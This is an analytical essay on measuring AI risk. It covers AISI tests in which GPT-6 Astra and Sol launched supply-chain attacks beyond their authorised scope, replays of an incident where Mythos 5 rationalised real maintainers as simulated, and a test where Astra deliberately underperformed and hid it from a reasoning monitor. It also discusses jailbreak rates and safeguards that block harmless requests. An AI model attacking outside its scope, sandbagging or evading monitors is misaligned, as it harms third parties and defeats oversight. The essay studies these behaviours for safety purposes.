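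AISI published results only two months after the incident, partly because it could create the situations it wanted to study, whereas medical researchers often have to wait for enough patients to take a drug and fall ill. But AISI's follow-up differed from the original incident more than a medical follow-up usually would. Mythos 5 had caused most of the trouble in July, while the September report covered OpenAI's models and used simulated people instead of real ones. AISI also acknowledged that a test based on a known incident is unlikely to find other kinds of misbehaviour.

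AISI had a model write the scenarios from a prompt describing what tends to bring out such behaviour, so they do not represent ordinary use either. Drug researchers sometimes enrol high-risk patients for a similar reason, since a trial with more heart attacks has more power to compare treatments. The comparison between Astra and Sol is therefore more useful than the 29% rate, which would greatly overstate the risk in most other work.

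### Why one account gives 29.2% and another 12%

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives more precise rates of 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for Sol. With 100 scenarios and five runs each, 29.2% would be 146 of 500 runs. Sol's 6.3% can't come from exactly 500 runs, because 31 would be 6.2% and 32 would be 6.4%, so its total was probably slightly different.

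Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports a much lower figure from AISI's work, 60 of 499 runs (12%). That figure comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document published on 3 September, 25 days before AISI's report.

Both tests had about 500 runs, and their exact intervals don't overlap (9.3% to 15.2% for the earlier figure and 25.2% to 33.4% for the later one), so neither the number of runs nor chance explains the gap. The most likely explanation is that AISI changed the test and the 12% describes an earlier version. Souly and colleagues say they made the simulation more realistic after earlier testing, for example by having the simulating model correct more of its own mistakes.

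If so, the measured rate more than doubled because of changes to the test. GPT-4 Turbo's score on CyberSecEval 2 also rose when testers gave the model better tools. Propensity depends on both the model and its setting, so a rate means little unless the setting is published with it.

Clearer instructions made a large difference in both rounds. When AISI explicitly prohibited internet access in the earlier version, the behaviour appeared in 2 of 500 runs. In the later version, Souly and colleagues added a sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, and tried it on the ten scenarios that had most often produced out-of-scope behaviour in early testing. Attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs (52%, interval 37.4% to 66.3%) to 4 of 49 (8.2%, interval 2.3% to 19.6%). Because the scenarios were otherwise the same, this is good evidence that the added sentence caused the drop.

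The intervals so far treat all 500 runs as independent, but five runs of one scenario will tend to have similar outcomes. In the worst case, all five always have the same outcome, and the test amounts to 100 independent trials. The interval for Astra would then be about 20% to 39%, and the one for Sol about 2% to 13%. These intervals still don't overlap, so the difference between the models holds even in the worst case.

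### When two attack rates can be compared

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) ranks the same two models the other way round, describing Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. According to Gooding, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time in one OpenAI test, while Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitoring flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol.

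*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses a clinical trial to explain when such rates can be compared. Suppose 65% of patients survive three years on a new treatment and 40% on the old one. Those figures describe the patients in the trial. To conclude that the new treatment is better, doctors must also believe that the figures are good estimates for future patients and that three-year survival is the right measure of success.

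They set two conditions for comparing *attack success rates*, which measure how often attempts to make a model misbehave succeed. The first, *conceptual coherence*, requires that the underlying quantities be worth comparing. Comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another would make no sense, however many patients took part. The second, *measurement validity*, requires that each rate accurately measure the quantity it is supposed to estimate.

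The underlying quantity in an AI test depends on what counts as a success, which requests or goals the test covers, and the conditions of the attempts. AISI's comparison of Astra with Sol does well on coherence because it used the same scenarios and the same definition of an attack for both models. OpenAI tested different work, so both rankings can be correct, OpenAI's for its coding tasks and AISI's for nearly impossible hacking challenges. A company choosing a coding assistant should give OpenAI's result more weight, and a laboratory running cybersecurity tests should be more concerned about AISI's.

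Even a small change in how testers combine the same runs can make a comparison misleading. If Astra attacks in 29% of runs and Sol in 6%, and the five runs of each scenario are independent, Sol will attack at least once in about 27% of scenarios. Anyone comparing that figure with Astra's 29% per run would find almost no difference between the models, but Astra's per-scenario figure would be 82%.

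Measurement validity is a greater problem for AISI's test. It measures how often a model reaches the last stage of an attack, which takes skill as well as willingness. Many runs ended while the model was still trying to create a fake account, so a less capable model could appear better behaved than a more capable one that was equally willing to attack. The rates for earlier stages help separate skill from willingness, because they show whether a model started an attack and got stuck or never started one. More runs might also have reached the last stage with a larger budget, so Souly and colleagues regard their rates as lower bounds.

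The models may also have noticed that the people and websites were simulated. AISI believes this may have contributed to some of Astra's attacks. If Astra attacked because it correctly recognised a simulation, and Sol held back because it didn't, the difference between 29% and 6% would be weak evidence of how they treat real people. Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of their replays of the July incident because its awareness of the simulation was too high for them to trust the results.

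Awareness of being tested can also lower the rate. Claude Opus 5.5, a later Anthropic model, never attacked in the replays, and Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often recognised a possible test of its alignment. Drug trials have a related problem when patients guess which treatment they are taking, which is why researchers try to blind patients to their treatment. AISI can't solve the problem just by telling a model less, because the clues are in the simulation itself.

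Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers still treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, because Mythos 5 also described real people as simulated. A model's claim that nobody will be hurt is a poor excuse if it makes the same claim when somebody might be. This is a sound reason to take Astra's attacks seriously, but it does not make 29% an estimate of the rate on the real internet.

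### The dispute over anecdotes

A year before the incident, several researchers, most of them at AISI, criticised the use of striking examples in research on AI *scheming*, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what people want. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues compare this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach sign language to apes. They argue that researchers in both fields relied too much on anecdotes, attributed human traits to their subjects too readily and lacked a clear theory of what they were looking for.

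In a famous anecdote from that period, a chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. Some researchers thought she had invented a compound word. Sceptics replied that she might have named the water and then the bird. Nobody could tell from one observation which explanation was right, or judge how remarkable the combination was without knowing how often she combined signs in ways that made no sense.

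The same criticism applies to some accounts of the July incident. A quotation from a model's written reasoning can make the model look cunning, but a reader needs to know how many transcripts the researchers searched to find it. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they picked some of their excerpts for clarity, but they also counted how often such reasoning appeared. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of attacking runs included explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems, so for some models most attacking runs contained none.

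The researchers also examined the reasons models gave for believing that the maintainer was simulated, and identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument. Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than any other model they tested. They found no clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer was real. If the models had just been careless, they should have made mistakes in both directions, so this supports the researchers' description of the behaviour as "motivated reasoning". However, the term comes from human psychology, and the result depends on the researchers' own judgement of which arguments were invalid.

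Summerfield and colleagues' objection is much stronger against claims about a model's goals or general tendencies than against the claim that an agent sent malicious code to a real project. The maintainer could read the proposed change, whereas observers had to interpret what Washoe meant by her two signs. AISI's later work also addresses part of the criticism, since the replays had controlled conditions and the Astra test had a denominator. Neither the replays nor the test would have happened without the original anecdote, just as many drug studies would never have started without a doctor's report of a single patient.

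### Acting before the rate is known

AISI responded before it had a rate for the behaviour. It described the behaviour as "possible, sustained, and new", and considered that enough to warrant attention. It began restricting internet access in its cybersecurity tests and building monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen.

A calculation supports that decision. A precaution that costs c per run and prevents an event that would cause harm H is worthwhile whenever the probability of the event is greater than c/H. Suppose that monitoring costs $50 a run, always works, and would prevent an attack that costs its victims $100,000. It pays for itself at any rate above 0.05%. The lower end of the interval is 10.0% for Mythos 5 and 0.07% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so monitoring would be justified for either model in tests like these. More runs would narrow the intervals without changing the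 decision.

A more disruptive precaution, such as withholding a model from all its users, requires a better estimate because it would deprive them of the model's benefits. The relevant probability would be the rate of such attacks in ordinary use. Neither the 122 runs nor 500 simulated runs designed to provoke the behaviour can supply that rate. If the possible harm is severe enough, a developer may still decide to withhold the model, but based on a judgement about the worst plausible case rather than a measured rate.

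## When one demonstration is enough to act: the Critical cyber rating of GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its work on GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had a dangerous capability. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had the capability, and two days later it released the model with restrictions. OpenAI made each of these decisions without a measured rate of harm.

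### What counts as Critical

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and requires stronger safeguards once a model crosses them. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two conditions for the Critical level in cybersecurity, either of which is enough:

1. The model can, without human intervention, find and develop working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". A *zero-day exploit* is an attack on a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.
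2. The model can devise and carry out new strategies for complete cyberattacks on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

Both conditions describe what a model can do, not how many people would use it for attacks or how often those attacks would succeed. The first requires exploits in "many" systems, so one is not enough, but it doesn't specify a number.

On 7 August, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that this was a preliminary assessment, not yet a Critical classification. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging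 Face breach* (2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

### The evidence for the rating

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the Critical rating on 1 September, the first for any of the company's models. One piece of evidence was a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into working attacks.

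That score is weaker evidence than it looks, because Astra may have learned about the flaws in training. In one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different known flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two zero-day flaws during this test.

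The strongest evidence came from tests on a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer. Experts gave Astra the source code and a goal, but no technical advice. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that their copy lacked some of the protections in the official release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that version, which took another 12 hours. In the kernel test, Astra found a way to turn an ordinary user's access into full control within 12 hours.

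These are existence proofs for two systems, and generalizing from them to "many" takes judgement. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Seven failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 35% on similar challenges, so they don't contradict the rating, but they leave doubt about how many well-protected systems Astra can break into.

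### Who can use the capability

OpenAI at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to widen access through Daybreak, its programme for approved defenders. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models for defensive work, and Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for tasks such as developing exploits. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches*, OpenAI controls access through measures including identity checks, monitoring and legal attestations.

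Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also affect ordinary users by stopping legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

OpenAI has since given defenders more resources. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, published on 5 November, introduced a model trained to find and validate exploitable flaws while staying within the scope researchers set. Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) identifies the model as a version of Astra. OpenAI also offers defenders $1 billion in credits, according to its *Daybreak* page.

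### Three grounds for crossing a threshold

A developer can treat a model as dangerous because someone has demonstrated the capability, because tests have failed to rule it out, or because the estimated rate of harm is too high. In August, OpenAI relied on the failure of tests to rule the capability out, and in September it relied on demonstrations.

Failure to rule out a capability isn't enough reason by itself to stop work, because it applies to every untested model. In practice, a developer also needs some positive sign, which for Astra was a set of strong preliminary results.

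OpenAI applied the same reasoning to biology. As a precaution, it treated Astra as High, the level below Critical, because the model exceeded the guideline scores on three of four tests of laboratory knowledge. OpenAI says further laboratory trials may change that conclusion.

Astra fell short of the guideline for the Critical level in biology on all four current tests, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. In one test, Astra predicted how well altered virus shells would assemble, scoring 0.528 against a guideline of 0.600. These results are weaker evidence than a demonstration would be, because the guidelines are preliminary and the tests measure skills related to weapons design rather than weapons design itself.

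A model could also score low on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of Sol's. This makes a low score less reassuring, though it doesn't show that Astra underperformed in the biology tests.

In June 2026 Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both findings can be true, because a model might save an expert team months of work on a known weapon without enabling the team to create a new one. An estimate of total harm would include that help, even though it falls outside a threshold for novel weapons.

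### Benefit to one person, harm to another

Drug regulators weigh a rate of harm against a rate of benefit. In VIGOR, rofecoxib led to about 16 fewer stomach events and four more heart attacks per 1,000 patients than naproxen. That is four stomach events avoided for each additional heart attack. A doctor could reasonably have considered that trade for a patient with a history of ulcers and a healthy heart, if the figures had been available in time. That patient would have faced both the risk and the benefit, and could have refused the drug.

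The people who benefit from Astra are often not the people it puts at risk. A software company may save money by using the model, while a hospital that never agreed to the risk may suffer an attack. The average effect on the two could look favourable and still be unacceptable to the hospital.

Some of the benefits do reach potential victims. According to Business Standard, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6-Cyber, an earlier model for defenders, had found more than 400 flaws in an operating-system kernel that could give attackers greater control. Repairing such a flaw protects everyone who installs the update. But the count doesn't show how many attacks were prevented, because criminals might never have found most of the flaws. Nobody can yet compare Astra's benefits with its harms as directly as doctors can compare ulcers with heart attacks.

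### What the threshold leaves out

The expected harm from attacks in a year is roughly

$$E = N \times s \times D$$

N is the number of attempts that would not have happened without the model, s is the proportion that succeed, and D is the average damage from a success. With 20 attempts, a 10% success rate and $50 million of damage per success, the expected harm is $100 million. With 2,000 attempts it is $10 billion, although the model's capability is the same. If each of the three numbers could be ten times higher or lower than the best guess, the total could be up to a thousand times higher or lower. (Attacks that the model makes more successful, but does not cause, would need a separate term.)

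A capability threshold avoids this uncertainty because it does not depend on N, the number of people who will try to misuse a model. Nobody can observe N before release, and it will change with the model's price, its publicity and the available alternatives. Testers can demonstrate an exploit in a laboratory, and that demonstration remains valid whatever the value of N.

OpenAI's approach does consider severity to some extent. Its threat analysis includes a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system with multibillion-dollar consequences. These scenarios help the company decide what to prevent, but without probabilities it can't use them to judge whether a restricted Astra is more or less dangerous than a weaker model that anyone can use. It also can't tell from the Critical label alone when safeguards have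 reduced the risk enough.

### How much evidence a release needs

Kaur derives a rule for deciding when to release a model without estimating the expected harm directly. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one. Release is the better choice if

$$P(\text{unsafe})\times L \le P(\text{safe})$$

Dividing by P(safe) × L shows that the odds that the model is unsafe must be no higher than 1/L. Those odds are the *prior odds*, meaning the odds before the test, multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the test result is if the model is unsafe than if it is safe. The developer should therefore release the model only if

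$$\text{likelihood ratio}\le\frac{1}{L\times\text{prior odds}}$$

Suppose a wrong release would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and the prior odds are even. To justify release, the test result must be at least 100 times as probable for a safe model as for an unsafe one, which means a likelihood ratio of 0.01 or less. If a red team flags 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, two clean campaigns give a ratio of 1/81, which is slightly too high. A third lowers it to 1/729, which is low enough.

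The same rule shows why one success can be enough to stop a release when the possible loss is large. Suppose a developer initially puts the odds that a model is unsafe at 1 to 1,000. With L = 100, it can release the model at any odds up to 1 to 100. A success in a test with a 5% false-positive rate multiplies the odds by 20, to 1 to 50, which is above the limit, so the developer should wait. If L were 10, the limit would be 1 to 10 and the developer could still release the model.

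This calculation treats a capable model as an unsafe one. A demonstration shows that Astra can write an exploit, but releasing it might be safe if its safeguards reliably stop criminals from using that ability. Restricting access can also reduce the damage from a wrong decision, which lowers L. The rule compares only release and delay, whereas OpenAI chose a restricted release.

The rule can also justify waiting too long. Clean results on a test that a dangerous model recognises 20% of the time can improve the odds at most fivefold. A developer that starts at even odds with L = 100 could never release a model based on that test, even a harmless one. To do so, it would have to start at odds of 1 to 20 or better, or find a test that is harder to recognise.

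Another mistake is to count the cost of delay one month at a time. Suppose a wrong release would cost $10 billion and each month of delay costs $100 million. L is 100 if the missing evidence takes a month to collect, but 10 if it takes ten months. A developer that considers only the next month will use L = 100 every time and may never stop waiting. While it waits, defenders go without a tool that could help them repair flaws, and attackers may obtain a similar model elsewhere.

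### How safe is safe enough?

L also depends on a value judgement about how much harm is acceptable, and on who makes it. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies have taken over a decision that belongs to democratic institutions. They are mainly concerned with military uses of AI, but their criticism also applies to a company that writes its own threshold, tests its own model and decides whether to release it.

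Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death per 10,000 people per year, similar to the risks people accept in everyday life. A regulator can compare a reactor's estimated risk with such a limit. The Critical threshold has no equivalent number, so a model can cross it without anyone having decided how many attacks or deaths would be too many.

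A single limit on average risk would also be insufficient, because it ignores whether deaths happen together. In a country of 50 million, Starr's limit allows 5,000 deaths a year. One disaster that kills 500,000 people once a century gives the same average risk per person, but many societies would consider it much worse. Safety engineers therefore distinguish *individual risk*, the annual chance that a given person dies, from *societal risk*, which concerns events that kill many people at once.

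Defenders of capability thresholds can reply that no credible rate exists for a kind of attack that has never happened. Kaur, for example, calls the underlying rates for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms "contested and largely unmeasured". Readers could mistake an invented probability for a measured one.

The reply is only partly convincing. Engineers can combine the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts to estimate the risk of a reactor accident that has never happened. That method works less well against attackers, who look for the weakest part and change their plans when one route fails. But a government can decide how much risk to tolerate even if no one can yet measure the risk precisely. The lack of data also doesn't justify letting the company that profits from a release choose the limit.

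Khlaaf and Myers West cite Starr's view that in a democratic society a technologist's role ends with quantifying the risk. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation and the company's leaders decide. The company can also change the rules, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework* reports that it was rewriting the framework in August as its models approached or crossed the thresholds. A rewrite may improve the rules, but a limit that a company can revise just as its model reaches it protects the public less than one set by a regulator.

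### From capability to safeguards

Once a developer accepts that a model has a dangerous capability, more demonstrations of it add little. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Lawrence Chan of METR describes how the safety argument changes. Developers used to argue that a model could not do dangerous things, but for a capable model they have to argue that it can't do them under close supervision. They therefore need to know how often the supervision fails.

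OpenAI has measured part of that rate. On a set of *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a model's refusals, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of cybersecurity requests, compared with 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI generated the prompts to defeat earlier models, which makes Sol look worse than it would in ordinary use. At 8.5% per attempt, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would still have a 59% chance of at least one success.

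In addition to Astra's own refusals, separate programs check its answers. If these programs miss 5% of harmful answers, and their errors are unrelated to Astra's, the combined failure rate is about 0.4%. If prompts that get past Astra's refusals also tend to get past the programs, so that the programs miss half of the harmful answers, the combined rate is about 4%. For biology, OpenAI trains the refusals separately from the checking programs to make such shared failures less likely.

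Four outside organisations looked for jailbreaks that got past the safeguards without making Astra less capable, and none found one that met OpenAI's criteria. If each organisation's work counts as one independent trial, the 95% upper bound on the chance that another organisation would succeed is 53%. OpenAI's own automated search, which had access to Astra's private reasoning and the internal safety policies, found jailbreaks that produced help with exploits. The company then added protections against them.

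A safeguard can also fail by blocking legitimate work. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that Astra's safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests they should have refused, up from 66.2% for Sol. But they also blocked 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. Because researchers can now measure both effects, they can weigh the added protection against the legitimate work it blocks, much as drug regulators weigh a drug's benefits against its harms.

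The safeguards especially hinder defenders, who need some of the same techniques as attackers. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write an exploit that proves a flaw is real with standard safeguards, and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For approved users, safety depends less on refusals and more on whether OpenAI has approved the right people. The relevant failure rate therefore includes how often a criminal passes the identity checks or takes over an approved account.

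OpenAI also has to guard against Astra attacking someone without being asked. In tests based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. On 9 September OpenAI added a warning to its safety document that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. AISI's supply-chain tests, published later that month, confirmed the warning. OpenAI's monitoring program can stop such attacks, but it runs alongside the model instead of approving each step first, so some harm may occur before it intervenes.

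Developers can compare safeguards by their failure rates even though nobody knows how many attackers there are and the number of attempts is disputed. If one safeguard lets through half as many harmful requests as another, the expected harm is half as large, whether there are ten attackers or 10,000, as long as they don't respond by trying more often.

A *universal jailbreak* is a prompt that works on many different requests. If one person finds one and publishes it, a safeguard that failed 1% of the time in testing may fail for almost everyone who copies the prompt. OpenAI thinks some probably exist for any model of this kind, and tries to make them slow and expensive to find. For these attacks, the share of prompts that fail in a test matters less than how long a skilled attacker needs to find one that works and how quickly the developer can then block it.
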